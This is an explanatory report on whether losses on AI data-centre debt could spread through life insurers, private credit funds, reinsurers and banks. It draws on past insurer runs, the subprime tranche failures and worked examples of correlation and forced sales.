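The railways and fibre networks turned out to be useful, as people who are relaxed about overbuilding often point out. Britain's railways carried passengers and freight for generations, and cheap fibre later helped companies offer streaming video and cloud computing. But an investment can benefit society even if the people who financed it are ruined.

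Some of the original investors do get their money back. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes a British railway mania in the 1830s that was wildly speculative but still made a profit for investors. Share prices collapsed, but the railways became successful a few years later. So a crash in AI shares wouldn't prove that the data centres were a mistake. But the success of the 1830s railways helped persuade people to invest in the 1840s, with much worse results.

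More often, the profits went to people who bought after the crash. Each pound invested in British railway shares at the bottom in 1849 earned about 2.8 times as much in dividends as a pound invested at the 1845 peak. The Northern Pacific's original bondholders had to exchange their bonds for shares before the railway finished its main line in 1883. In 2003, a Singaporean company paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, which had owed its lenders $12.4 billion. Level 3 bought Global Crossing in 2011 for about $3 billion, including its debt.

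Low sale prices for bankrupt companies' assets can also hurt lenders to companies that survived the crash. Someone who buys a bankrupt data centre for 40% of what it cost to build can charge much lower rents and still make a profit. Competitors still carrying their original debts have to match those rents or lose customers, and some may then default too.

A life insurer could avoid selling when prices are lowest by taking over a failed data centre and waiting for demand to recover. In the meantime, it would need enough surplus to absorb the loss and enough cash to pay policyholders. It would probably also have to find a tenant willing to buy new chips, because the ones it helped finance might be obsolete by then.

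## How have insurers and structured credit failed before?

An insurer can wait for a failed data centre to recover only if its customers don't withdraw their money. They usually don't, partly because of surrender charges. But since 1990 customers and lenders have run on several large American life insurers, and some of those insurers could probably have paid everyone with more time.

### Executive Life, 1991

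Executive Life of California offered savers higher rates than its rivals and bought junk bonds to pay for them. Its assets grew 21-fold during the 1980s, to $13.2 billion. In 1990, junk bonds made up 63% of its assets, roughly ten times the industry's average share. An 8.3% loss on those bonds would have wiped out its surplus and bond reserves, according to *The Failures of Four Large Life Insurers* (Fogel, 1992), Senate testimony from Congress's auditing agency.

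Even the insurer's thin $474 million surplus was partly artificial, because $300 million of it was borrowed. In 1990, the insurer also paid reinsurers $3.5 million for contracts that reduced its reported obligations by $147 million, although the reinsurers had no duty to pay any claims.

The run took more than a year:

1. The parent company announced an $847 million charge for bond defaults and losses in 1989. In February 1990 Drexel Burnham Lambert, the investment bank that had sold Executive Life its junk bonds, collapsed.
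2. Policyholders withdrew about $4 billion during 1990 from Executive Life and its New York subsidiary. By the spring of 1991 the total was about $5 billion, as CNNMoney (1991) reported.
3. California's regulator took control in April 1991 and froze withdrawals. Families still received death benefits in full, but 75,000 people living on annuities got only 70% of their payments.
4. An affiliate of the French bank Crédit Lyonnais bought the bonds, and a new insurer, Aurora, took over the policies. State guaranty associations, which other insurers fund, added money.

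By 2006, about 85% of customers had received full value, and the average recovery was 87%, according to the Geneva Association's *U.S. and Japan Life Insurers Insolvencies Case Studies* (2015).

The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, says there was no contagion to comparable insurers. Fogel reports that the takeover set off runs at First Capital and Fidelity Bankers, which had 36% and 40% of their assets in junk bonds. States seized both in May 1991. The two accounts are compatible because savers left two insurers that owned the same kind of bonds, not life insurers in general.

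### Mutual Benefit, 1991

Two months later, Mutual Benefit of New Jersey failed. It was a much older and more respectable company, founded in 1845, with about $14 billion of assets. It had invested more heavily in commercial mortgages and property than other life insurers, and the property market had declined.

Rating agencies downgraded Mutual Benefit, and large institutional customers such as pension plans began to leave. The company had met its regulator in April but publicly denied that its position was precarious, according to the trade newsletter Insurance Observer. Withdrawals sped up after further downgrades in May and July, and on 15 July the company asked the state to take over. The Los Angeles Times' *Mutual Benefit Insurance Fails After Run on Assets* (1991) reported that the state's plan let the company keep paying death benefits, health claims and annuities but stopped policy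 loans and other withdrawals.

The regulator's plan allowed seven years to sell the property, cut the interest credited to customers and imposed withdrawal charges that shrank each year. A group of life insurers guaranteed the large institutional contracts that the guaranty associations didn't cover. Much of the property recovered in value. Customers who stayed got all their principal back with interest, but they lost access to their savings for years and earned less on them.

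This is the most encouraging precedent for an insurer with bad data-centre loans, but it applies only to the buildings, because most AI chips would be obsolete before the seven years ended.

### General American, 1999

General American, a St. Louis insurer, had borrowed $6.8 billion from institutional investors through funding agreements. Many of the contracts had a "seven-day put", a clause that let the investor demand full repayment at a week's notice. The company invested the money in higher-yielding assets that were hard to sell.

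General American thought this was safe. *Liquidity Modeling and Management* (Fowler, Button and Hill, 2001), a discussion among actuaries, explains that the company paid unusually high interest so that a client who needed cash would withdraw it from elsewhere first. This worked only as long as clients trusted General American.

In late July 1999 General American Life ended its reinsurance arrangement with ARM Financial Group, which had covered about half of the contracts, and took back $3.4 billion of obligations. Moody's then downgraded General American to A3, still well inside investment grade, and investors demanded about $5 billion back. Bond sales usually took three days to settle, so the company had only a couple of days to find buyers, who offered less once they knew it had to sell quickly. It went under state supervision on 10 August, and on 26 August MetLife agreed to buy its parent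 for $1.2 billion (CNNMoney's *MetLife buys GenAmerica* (1999)).

General American was probably solvent, but it couldn't turn its assets into cash within a week. The Insurance Observer estimated the insurer's losses from the episode at $400–600 million, less than half of its $1.3 billion surplus.

Policies continued unchanged, but the policyholders also owned the company, so they bore the cost of the forced sale. Missouri's regulator later claimed in a lawsuit that the crisis had destroyed $1 billion of value, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Missouri Department Sues Morgan Stanley Over General American's Demise* (2004). The run also spread to ING, a much larger group, whose clients returned some of their contracts because they feared the market in general.

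In the 2007–08 crisis, institutional investors pulled $18 billion from American life insurers. Foley-Fisher, Narajabad and Verani (2020), in *Self-Fulfilling Runs*, estimate that self-fulfilling expectations amplified at least 40% of that run, meaning that investors left partly because they expected others to leave. Leaving can be sensible even for an investor who thinks the insurer is sound, because the last to leave has to rely for repayment on the assets the insurer couldn't sell.

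### AIG's two separate problems, 2008

AIG's life insurers had their own problem, separate from the credit default swaps that people usually blame for the company's collapse. Their problem is closer to the one this report examines. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2014) distinguishes between the two.

The life insurers' problem came from **securities lending**. They lent bonds to banks and brokers in exchange for cash collateral, which the borrowers could usually reclaim at a day's notice by returning the bonds. Insurers normally keep that cash in safe, short-term investments, but AIG had put 65% of it into mortgage-backed and similar securities by the end of 2007. The programme's debt to borrowers peaked at $88.4 billion.

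In August 2008 AIG reported large losses, and borrowers started to leave its securities lending programme. They withdrew $5.2 billion on 15 September alone and demanded $24 billion between 12 and 30 September. AIG couldn't sell the mortgage securities at an acceptable price, and it eventually lost at least $21 billion on the programme.

AIG Financial Products, which wasn't an insurer, sold the **credit default swaps**. It had sold protection on $527 billion of debt, but the trouble came mostly from the $78 billion that covered complicated securities backed largely by mortgages. AIG had to hand over collateral when those securities lost value or its own rating fell. When all three main agencies downgraded it on 15 September, the total collateral demanded rose by $8.6 billion from the previous working day. By the next day, losses on this part of the business had passed $33.9 billion.

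The Federal Reserve gave A.I.G. an $85 billion credit line and later added $38 billion (Walsh, 2008, *A Question for A.I.G*). Within two weeks, $13.3 billion of the first loan had gone to A.I.G.'s life insurers, and their policyholders lost nothing. McDonald and Paulson find that several of the largest of these insurers would have looked insolvent without the new capital. Eric Dinallo, then New York's insurance regulator, disagreed and told Congress that the life companies would have been solvent by about $10 billion.

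AIG had insisted that its mortgage investments would be repaid in full. They weren't, but by 2014 the write-downs on the securities from both businesses came to only about 4% of principal. McDonald and Paulson think the final figure will be higher. But AIG nearly failed because of the price of these securities in one month, years before most of the write-downs were made.

An insurer can therefore need cash urgently even if no annuity customer leaves. Anyone who sells Barclays protection on its AI debt could face similar demands if the contracts require collateral.

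### PHL Variable, a failure without a run

PHL Variable, a Connecticut insurer, ran out of money slowly. Low interest rates and poor investments weakened it throughout the 2010s. Nassau, an insurance group backed by the private equity firm Golden Gate Capital, bought PHL's parent and put in more than $200 million, but moved PHL out of the group in 2021, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *A decade in decline*. Golden Gate later declined to add more money.

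Connecticut put PHL under supervision in March 2023 and took control of the insurer in May 2024, when its liabilities exceeded its assets by about $900 million. That shortfall has since grown to $2.294 billion, on liabilities of $6.05 billion, according to audited accounts (Mealey's, *PHL Audit Shows $6B In Liabilities, $2.3B Negative Surplus Amid Rehabilitation* (2026)). PHL therefore has about 62 cents in assets for each dollar it owes.

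Regulators limited PHL Variable's payments and now plan to liquidate the company, probably in 2027. They expect guaranty associations to protect about 70% of policyholders in full, according to *PHL Variable prepares for liquidation amid buyer search* (Insurance Business, 2026). People with large life insurance policies could do much worse. Araullo's *Policyholders face $120 million in losses as PHL Variable slides into liquidation* reports that one group paid $20 million in premiums to keep its coverage and says it stands to lose more than $120 million in benefits. The state may sue Golden Gate and Nassau. Nassau says the accusations have no merit.

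Freezing withdrawals stops a run, but it can't replace missing assets. Mutual Benefit's customers got their principal back because its property recovered.

### How did AAA subprime securities fail?

Many of the securities that hurt AIG had top ratings. They came from securitisations, which are divided into senior and junior layers called tranches. A senior tranche can be much safer than the loans behind it, provided the loans don't all default together.

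*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) starts with a pool of two $1 bonds, each with a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The junior tranche loses its dollar if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche loses its dollar only if both do. If p is each bond's chance of default and ρ is the correlation between the defaults, the chance that both default is p² + ρp(1 − p).

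If the bonds' defaults are uncorrelated, the senior tranche has a 1% chance of default. At a correlation of 0.1 the chance is 1.9%, and at 0.2 it is 2.8%. If the bonds always default together, it is 10%, the same as for each bond.

Coval and colleagues then simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default over five years. The senior tranche, which made up 88% of each pool, earned a AAA rating. Doubling the bonds' default risk lowered the tranche's rating to A+ but reduced its expected payoff by only 0.01%.

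The serious damage came from repackaging. If a bank combines the middle tranches from all 40 pools and divides them again, the middle tranche of the new pool can also get a AAA rating. But that tranche's expected payoff falls by 25% if the correlation within the original pools rises from 20% to 60%, and by half if the bonds' default risk doubles instead.

By 2006, other structured securities backed 55% of collateralised debt obligations (securities built from pools of debt), up from 2.6% in 1998. The underlying mortgages were also riskier than the ratings assumed. Lenders had lowered their standards, there was little history of subprime defaults, and many loans in a pool came from the same places and years. One of Fitch's models assumed that house prices would always rise. Of 30 AAA tranches that Merrill Lynch sold in 2007, 27 fell to junk. An index of BBB subprime securities from early 2007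 was trading at about 5 cents on the dollar by August 2008.

### What if ten data centres share a customer?

Suppose an investor pools ten $10 million loans, each to a different data centre. Each loan has a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, which corresponds to a BB+ rating, and pays nothing if it defaults. Junior investors take the first $30 million of losses, so senior investors lose money only if at least four loans default.

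Now suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI slump. Each loan has a 32% chance of default in a slump and 2% otherwise. The average chance of default is still 5%, and the default correlation is only about 0.17.

| How the loans are related | Chance that senior investors lose money | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | AAA |
| Same exposure to an AI slump | 4% | just below investment grade |
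| Same tenant, which fails or survives | 5% | BB+ |

The ratings use default rates that Coval and colleagues took from Fitch. No loan is riskier in the second row than in the first, yet the senior tranche's rating falls from AAA to junk. With a single tenant, a loss is only slightly more likely, but if it happens, senior investors lose all $70 million.

A rating agency could repeat the mistake of the agencies that rated subprime securities if it underestimated how much data centres depend on the same demand. As with subprime, it would have little history against which to check its estimate.

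But data-centre debt differs from subprime in ways that should limit the damage. Securitisations are only a small part of it, and a typical one pools leases or loans once, without the repackaging of securities into new securities that did so much harm in subprime. Investors can also count the tenants behind ten data centres much more easily than they can investigate thousands of homeowners.

Corporate guarantees also help protect lenders, whereas no company with Meta's profits guaranteed subprime mortgages. Losses can still be correlated, because one company may guarantee several projects. Lenders have swapped many small risks for a few large ones, which benefits them as long as the guarantors can pay.

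### Would a run be harder now?

In each of the four runs, the insurer held assets it couldn't sell quickly at full price and owed money to creditors who could demand it at short notice. Bad news or a downgrade then started the withdrawals. The speed of the withdrawals depended mostly on the contracts. Executive Life lost about $5 billion in a little over a year, while General American faced demands for the same amount within days.

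Regulators and insurers have fixed some of these problems. The failures of 1991 helped bring about the risk-based capital rules, which would make a portfolio like Executive Life's very expensive to hold. The Retirement Income Journal argues that Executive Life and today's private-equity-backed insurers have too many similarities to be a coincidence. The comparison is fair for high yields and heavy use of reinsurance, but not for bonds, because today's insurers own few junk bonds, even if generous private ratings hide some of the risk.

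Funding agreements no longer typically let investors demand repayment at seven days' notice either. After General American failed, a group of state regulators leaned towards requiring more disclosure and a senior officer's certification, rather than a ban or extra capital. But ThinkAdvisor's *Life Insurers CAN Face Dangerous Runs* (2019) reports a warning from Federal Reserve economists that funding agreements and securities lending still leave many life insurers with more funding that investors can withdraw quickly.

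Ordinary annuities have better protection. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Report of the Life Liquidity Work Group* (2000) gives the example of a surrender charge that starts at 7% and falls to zero over seven years. Some contracts also have a market value adjustment, which reduces the payout when interest rates have risen. Suppose a customer has $100,000 in an annuity that pays 5% for five more years, and new annuities pay 7%. Switching would be worth about $9,000 to the customer today. A 7% charge would take only $7,000 of that, so switching would still be worthwhile. A market value adjustment would cancel the whole $9,000 gain, and the customer would still have to pay the surrender charge.

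These protections deter customers looking for a better rate more than customers who fear losing their money. Someone who expects to lose 13%, the average loss at Executive Life, would rather pay 7% to get out. The Academy also warns that an adjustment with a fixed formula is less effective in a crisis.

Many individual policies let the insurer delay surrender payments for up to six months, a rule that dates from the 1930s. That would have given General American plenty of time to sell bonds, but it would be much too short for an insurer waiting for a new tenant to lease an empty data centre. Using the clause might also convince other customers to leave.

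## How could data-centre losses spread through the financial system?

A run can ruin an insurer without hurting anyone but its customers and owners. Data-centre losses threaten the wider financial system only if they reach firms that didn't make the original loans, or if they stop healthy borrowers from getting credit. Some of the ways this could happen are already visible in a mild form. Others have caused trouble in the past but not yet with AI debt, and a few are only theoretical.

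### One customer, several bonds

On 30 October 2026, S&P changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative. It did the same for Beignet and Sopaipilla, the vehicles that borrowed for Meta's campuses in Louisiana and Texas. One decision about Meta therefore affected three sets of bonds.

S&P was concerned about Meta's leverage, the ratio of its debt to its yearly earnings. This ratio was about 0.1 in 2025 and could pass 1.0, the limit for Meta's AA− rating, in 2027, according to Estrada (2026), in *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks*. S&P forecasts a ratio of 1.3 in 2028, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta faces S&P downgrade as 2027 AI capex forecast tops $225bn*. Most of the increase comes from leased data centres, because S&P counts leases as debt, though it does not count Meta's guarantee at Hyperion. S&P also expects Meta's free operating cash flow to total minus $132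 billion from 2026 to 2028. Meta replied that its AI investments are already producing stronger engagement and better returns for businesses.

S&P's change of Meta's outlook to negative has had little direct effect so far. S&P may cut the rating within two years, but a one-notch cut would leave Meta well inside investment grade, as IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) points out. Insurers would also need little extra capital, only about $0.2 million for each $100 million they held of a bond that fell from A to A−.

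Schmedders argues that the technology giants could cause much more damage by cutting their spending plans, even if they kept paying their debts. Investors might then mark down several investments at once, and lenders might hesitate to finance new projects.

A cut in data-centre spending could plausibly spread losses, but not to every lender. It would hurt CoreWeave, chip makers and developers still looking for tenants. Meta's own bonds would probably become safer, because S&P's complaint is that Meta spends too much. For Beignet's lenders, Meta would be a stronger guarantor but a tenant more likely to leave.

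### Pimco sells half

Schmedders reports that by late October 2026, Pimco had sold about half of its Hyperion debt and half of its Oracle data-centre debt, both at a profit. Bond prices then fell because companies were issuing so much new debt.

Investors can therefore lose money on these bonds even if every tenant pays on time. An investor who paid 110 for a Beignet bond would lose 9% if the price went back to 100. A life insurer usually wouldn't have to record the loss, because it keeps such bonds in its accounts at cost. A bond fund would have to show it immediately, and some of its investors might withdraw their money.

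The fall matters more to companies that still need to borrow. Hyperscalers sold more than $200 billion of bonds in the American market in 2026, according to a Swedish account of the European Central Bank's (ECB) November review of financial stability (Colliander, 2026). They now pay more to borrow than other companies with the same credit ratings, especially on long bonds. The ECB says this may mean that investors find the ratings too generous. It could also mean that investors already own as much of this debt as they want. An executive at the trading firm Citadel said in October that the credit market was "getting jammed right now", as Duarte and Shaw report.

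A shortage of buyers could spread as follows:

1. Bond investors demand higher interest on new data-centre debt.
2. A finished building's rent then supports less debt, so its owner can't raise enough to repay the construction loan.
3. The bank has to extend the loan, which leaves it with less room for new ones.
4. Other developers can't start building, even if they have good tenants.
5. Builders and equipment makers lose orders, and some of them have debts too.

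Banks can abruptly stop lending to data centres even if no borrower has defaulted. For example, a bank that limits its data-centre lending to $10 billion and sells each loan after two years can make about $5 billion of new loans a year. If it can't sell its existing loans, it has no room under that limit to make new ones.

Only the first step has clearly happened. Lenders financed Meta's El Paso campus in July, but at a higher interest rate. CoreWeave has stopped selling unsecured notes and will not resume unless yields fall. OpenAI has reportedly cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion, which suggests that shareholders are becoming more cautious too.

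There is also evidence that the rise in borrowing costs has mostly been limited to the companies that borrow. In a letter to two members of the European Parliament, ECB president Christine Lagarde (2026) wrote that large bond sales had raised the hyperscalers' own borrowing costs but had only small, temporary effects on similar companies' bonds. The ECB found no significant effect on government bond yields. This is limited evidence about the effects of heavier borrowing, because hyperscalers had only about €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding in August.

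Long maturities slow this kind of contagion. Beignet repays its bonds gradually until 2049, so it doesn't need new lenders next year. Owners with construction loans and companies like CoreWeave have much less time. Higher yields may eventually attract new buyers, but some of these borrowers' loans could come due first.

### Who is last out of a private credit fund?

Private credit funds had a wave of withdrawal requests in early 2026 because investors were worried about loans to software companies that might lose customers to AI, not about data centres. Some of these companies were struggling to repay their loans as interest rates rose, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*.

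The funds that lend to software companies also finance AI data centres. If AI does well, their software loans may go bad, but their data-centre loans should be safer. If AI disappoints, the opposite should happen. A fund with both kinds of loan is therefore partly protected, but investors may try to withdraw their money without first working out how much of each it holds.

Funds sold to individuals typically let investors withdraw every quarter but pay out no more than about 5% of the fund each time. If investors in a $10 billion fund ask for $1.5 billion, the fund pays $500 million, and each of them gets a third of what they asked for. If the owners of 40% of the fund want to leave, paying them takes about two and a half years, even if the fund's loans keep their value.

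The limit on withdrawals prevents the fund from having to sell loans quickly for whatever buyers offer. But the fund can't lend developers the cash it is saving for departing investors. Withdrawals are therefore more likely to affect data centres by reducing new lending than by causing a sudden fall in the price of existing loans. The investors who stay may also end up with a worse portfolio, since the fund will probably sell its most marketable loans first.

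Concern about the funds has already spread to insurers. By April, insurance was one of the worst-performing sectors in the US investment-grade bond index, and big insurers' shares had trailed the wider market, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Sector's Private Credit Ties Has Investors Concerned* (2026). A bond manager at Wellington Management said, "When people are worried about asset prices, they sell insurance companies."

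Lower bond prices raise the interest an insurer has to pay on new funding agreements, though they don't take money away from it. An insurer that relies on these notes could therefore become less profitable because of software loans it doesn't own. This is mild contagion, and it has been limited to investors. These reports contain no sign that annuity customers left.

### What can an insurer sell in a hurry?

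Withdrawals by policyholders would be more dangerous. An insurer normally pays them from new premiums, interest and maturing bonds. If those aren't enough, it has to sell investments, and life insurers now own more assets that are hard to sell.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago compared how often insurers sell different kinds of bonds. The Chicago Fed's *Privately Placed Debt on Life Insurers' Balance Sheets* (2024) covers the years 2005 to 2022:

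| | Public bonds | Private placements |
|---|---|---|
| Share of holdings sold each year | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| How insurers usually sell | almost 90% through a broker-dealer | 80% directly to another investor |

A broker-dealer can buy a bond immediately and look for another buyer later. An insurer selling directly has to find a pension fund or another insurer that wants the bond and negotiate the terms. Insurers still sold some private placements during the 2008 crisis, at about the same rate as before.

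Insurers buy many of these bonds to hold until maturity, so the lower rate may mean that they didn't want to sell more, not that they couldn't. The Chicago Fed economists think one troubled insurer could probably sell some private placements without a large discount. The greater worry is that if the whole industry needed cash, the usual buyers would be trying to sell too.

An insurer might sell its public bonds instead, but that can also be expensive because older bonds lose value when yields rise. A 20-year bond that pays 4% is worth only about 77% of its face value if new bonds pay 6%. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) reports that long-term government yields have risen to their highest levels in two decades.

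The insurer with $100 billion of assets and an $8 billion surplus owes its customers $92 billion. If they withdrew 10% of that, it would need $9.2 billion. To raise it all from such bonds, the insurer would have to sell $11.9 billion of them at a loss of $2.7 billion, or a third of its surplus. A 7% surrender charge would recover only about $0.6 billion. In practice, the insurer would sell short-term bonds first, because they lose much less when yields rise.

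In this example, the insurer doesn't sell any data-centre debt, but the more of its portfolio an insurer can't sell, the more of its other assets it has to sell. Those sales push down the prices of ordinary bonds, causing losses for many investors who never lent to a data centre.

Insurers have had runs like this before, but not yet over data-centre loans. For the damage to be serious, an insurer would need both large losses and a lot of money that customers could withdraw quickly. Another Chicago Fed analysis modelled losses on commercial mortgages and found at most two large insurers with both that kind of funding and losses above 5% of capital. Insurers are more vulnerable to withdrawals by institutions. Federal Reserve economists estimated that 14 insurers had short-notice funding equal to almost seven times their usual quarterly swings in cash flow, as ThinkAdvisor reported in 2019.

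Surrender charges and the right to delay payments would slow ordinary customers, which helps most when an insurer's loans take months to sell.

### Do insurers own the same loans?

If insurers own the same private debt, a forced sale by one could cut the value of the others' holdings. The Chicago Fed's *Assessing Life Insurers' Interconnectedness Through Corporate Credit Investments* (2026) tests whether this risk has grown. Life insurers together own most of the typical private placement, so few other investors are there to buy if they sell.

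The study compares portfolios using cosine similarity. If *a* and *b* are the shares of two insurers' portfolios invested in each bond, the similarity is Σab ÷ (√Σa² × √Σb²). It is 0 if the insurers have no bonds in common and 1 if their portfolios are identical. If one insurer splits its money equally between bonds X and Y, and another splits its money equally between X and Z, the similarity is 0.25 ÷ 0.5, or 0.5.

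The average similarity of insurers' private placement portfolios was only 0.062 in 2016 and fell to 0.056 in 2024. Insurers bought more private debt but spread it across more borrowers. The similarity of their public bond portfolios also fell, from 0.162 to 0.147.

The economists also looked for pairs of insurers that hold the same unusual bonds more often than chance would explain. For private placements, the share of such pairs rose from 19.1% to 21.2%. The insurers in these pairs often have the same asset manager. Resolution Life had such links with 51 insurers in 2021 and 66 in 2024, after it began a partnership with Blackstone. Athene had links with more than 40. MassMutual, which owns the most private placements but arranges many of them itself, had links with five.

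The study concludes that the risk of contagion through forced sales is limited. Most of the highly connected insurers are small and don't have unusually large private holdings, while the larger ones tend to hold money that customers can't easily withdraw.

This is good evidence against a general claim that private credit has made insurers more alike, but much weaker evidence about data centres, because the figures stop at the end of 2024, before Beignet sold any bonds, and the method counts different bonds as different investments. If one insurer's only private bond came from Beignet and another's came from Sopaipilla, their measured similarity would be zero, although both would depend on Meta.

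### When annuities come back from Bermuda

An insurer that has never bought data-centre debt can still end up owning some if its offshore reinsurer fails, because it may have to take back the annuities it passed to the reinsurer, along with the assets backing them.

Suppose the insurer with the $8 billion surplus owns no data-centre debt itself. It has passed another $20 billion of annuities to a reinsurer in Bermuda, which holds $21 billion of investments to pay for them, including $6 billion of data-centre debt.

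1. The data-centre debt loses a third of its value, or $2 billion. The reinsurer now has $19 billion of investments and owes $20 billion, so it fails.
2. The US insurer takes back the annuities and the investments. The missing $1 billion comes out of its surplus, which falls to $7 billion.
3. It also needs capital for the $19 billion of investments it has just received. If they need as much per dollar as its own, its capital falls from 4.4 times the requirement to 3.2 times.
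4. It now owns $4 billion of data-centre debt that it didn't choose, and its customers may start to ask questions.

The insurer survives, but its capital ratio falls almost as much as if the insurer had lost 30% on a large data-centre portfolio of its own. A reinsurer usually has several clients, so its failure could weaken a number of insurers in the same week.

Collateral makes this less damaging. Reinsurers often put the investments in a trust for the US insurer, or let the insurer keep them on its own books. In the example, this is why the insurer recovers the full $19 billion without sharing it with the reinsurer's other creditors. But the investments can still lose value, and collateral made up of data-centre debt would be worth least when the insurer needed it.

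Insurers have had to take back transferred obligations at a bad time before, as General American did shortly before its run in 1999. For data-centre debt, this risk is still hypothetical, and it is hard to measure because many offshore vehicles don't disclose what they own.

### Banks that lend to the lenders

Banks lend to private credit funds as well as to data centres. In May 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the financial system for the major economies, put banks' credit lines to private credit at about $220 billion. Commercial estimates range from $270 billion to $500 billion. Only part of this lending is related to AI, but the gap between the estimates makes it hard to say how much banks could lose.

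The funds' investors take losses before the banks do. Suppose a fund has $1 billion of loans, which it paid for with $400 million from investors and $600 million from a bank. Under its contract with the bank, the fund can't owe more than 65% of what its loans are worth. If the loans lose 20% of their value, the investors lose half their money and the bank loses nothing.

But the bank's loan is now limited to 65% of $800 million, or $520 million, so the fund has to repay $80 million. It may have to sell loans to do so while its investors are asking to withdraw. The collateral that protects the bank therefore adds to the pressure on the fund and on the prices of the assets it sells.

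Banks have already lost money through private lending to other industries. The collapses of First Brands and Tricolor in the United States and Market Financial Solutions in Britain left some big banks with large losses, the Financial Times reports. All three were heavily involved in asset-backed lending. Their failures show that collateral doesn't always protect lenders from losses, but they aren't evidence of how good the collateral on AI loans is.

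Barclays is in talks to buy protection on more than $10 billion of AI debt, which would move some risk from the bank to insurers. Duarte and Shaw describe the talks as exploratory.

The plan could make Barclays safer while increasing total debt. Regulators let a bank hold less capital against a loan that someone else has insured, and Barclays wants to use the freed capital to lend more. If the insurers couldn't pay, Barclays would face losses on the old loans as well as the new ones.

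In a survey published in May by the insurance broker Willis, several insurers that protect banks against loan losses said they were at or near their limit for data-centre exposure. These limits stop insurers from taking on too much risk, but leave banks with loans they had hoped to hedge.

European banks look able to cope with data-centre losses. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says they have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets, but could lose money through their links with other financial firms. Banks also borrow from investment funds, which might withdraw their money if they needed cash. American banks are more exposed, although the Federal Reserve's figure of nearly $1 trillion for the largest ones covers much more than data centres.

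### Why the ECB looks at share prices first

In her letter, Lagarde expects that an AI slump would reach the euro area mainly through falling share prices and market contagion, because investors there still own little AI debt. She says a cheaper open-source model, or a shortage of energy or chips, could start the fall.

Shares are a much larger exposure. Colliander reports that American technology and AI companies make up 16–26% of the shares held by euro-area investors other than banks. If those companies' shares fell by 30%, the investors would lose roughly 5–8% of their share portfolios. That would weaken a pension fund but wouldn't normally make it fail.

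The ECB warned in its November review that losses could then spread from shares to bonds, because the companies now depend on borrowing. It estimates that the big technology companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at the end of June, far more than the debt on their balance sheets. That is about four times Moody's figure for the hyperscalers' leases in February, but the ECB's total probably covers more than leases, since Lagarde describes such commitments as promises to lease or buy AI infrastructure. A company whose shares have collapsed still has to keep these promises, but it can no longer raise money cheaply by selling new shares.

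The review also finds that much of the debt will outlast the chips it pays for, and it expresses concern about the wave of companies selling shares to the public for the first time. ECB staff expect these sales to raise about $212 billion in 2026, compared with $44 billion in 2025. They can pass unmeasured risks to buyers who know less about the companies, including private savers.

Investors who borrow to buy shares can spread losses fastest. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund told a conference in Portugal that his biggest worry was "leverage by the borrowers" combined with "leverage by the investors", according to ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount*. In July 2026, the American hedge fund Situational Awareness nearly collapsed. Its assets fell from about $45 billion to $10 billion after AI bets made with borrowed money went wrong,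 Colliander reports.

Suppose an investor has $10 billion and borrows another $10 billion to buy AI shares. If the shares fall by 20%, the investor loses $4 billion, or 40% of its own money. It still owes $10 billion but has only $6 billion of its own money left. If its lenders won't let its debt exceed its own money, it has to sell $4 billion of shares to repay debt, which pushes prices down for everyone else. An investor with $10 billion of the same shares and no debt loses $2 billion and doesn't have to sell anything.

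## What would turn an AI investment slump into a financial crisis?

When share prices crash, investors become poorer. In a recession, output falls and people lose jobs. In a financial crisis, savers and lenders try to withdraw their money from many institutions at once, and even sound businesses lose access to credit. The telecoms bust brought a crash and a short recession but no banking crisis, while 2008 brought all three.

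AI shares fell a long way in the autumn of 2026. A recession or a financial crisis would need more than that.

### How much would a crash cut spending?

People who own shares spend less when prices fall. The economist Josh Bivens estimates the effect in EPI's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S* (EPI is the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank):

1. American households own about $40 trillion of shares, and the market is priced at about 40 times companies' yearly earnings.
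2. If that ratio fell to 30, slightly above its long-run average, and earnings stayed the same, households would lose about $10 trillion.
3. They would spend about 2 cents less for each dollar lost, or $200 billion in total. That is 0.65% of GDP.

Relative to the economy, the loss of wealth would be about half as large as in the housing crash and the share-price fall that followed it. Each dollar lost would also do less damage, because people cut their spending two or three times as much for a dollar of lost housing wealth as for a dollar lost on shares.

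Companies would cut their investment too. If the five hyperscalers spent 30% less than the $755 billion expected for 2026, they would cut about $225 billion. Bivens thinks a third or more of AI equipment may be imported, so perhaps $150 billion of the cut would fall on American production, or 0.5% of GDP. Together, the two effects equal a little over 1% of GDP. Forecasters expected the US economy to grow by about 2%, according to *AI and Financial Stability* (Slok, 2026), which an Apollo economist prepared as remarks for the ECB. Growth would therefore roughly halve. That would not be a recession by itself, but it could become one if high interest rates were already holding the economy back.

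The same arithmetic suggests that the fall in AI shares up to mid-November had a small effect on American spending. AI suppliers lost $4.2 trillion of market value, which would cut spending by at most $84 billion, or 0.3% of GDP, and by less if foreigners owned many of the shares.

Bivens also saw little sign that the boom's financing could make a slump much worse, because companies were paying for most of their investment out of profits. But his data end in 2025, before the hyperscalers' heaviest borrowing, and his view of the debt risk has held up less well than his estimate of the spending effect.

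### What would a crisis need?

A financial crisis would need most of these things to happen within a fairly short time:

- AI companies earn far less than they have promised to pay.
- Tenants leave their data centres or stop paying rent.
- Buildings and chips lose value everywhere at once.
- The losses fall on holders who have borrowed heavily, or whose customers and investors can withdraw their money.
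- Nobody with cash wants to buy what those holders have to sell.
- Governments and central banks act too late or not at all.

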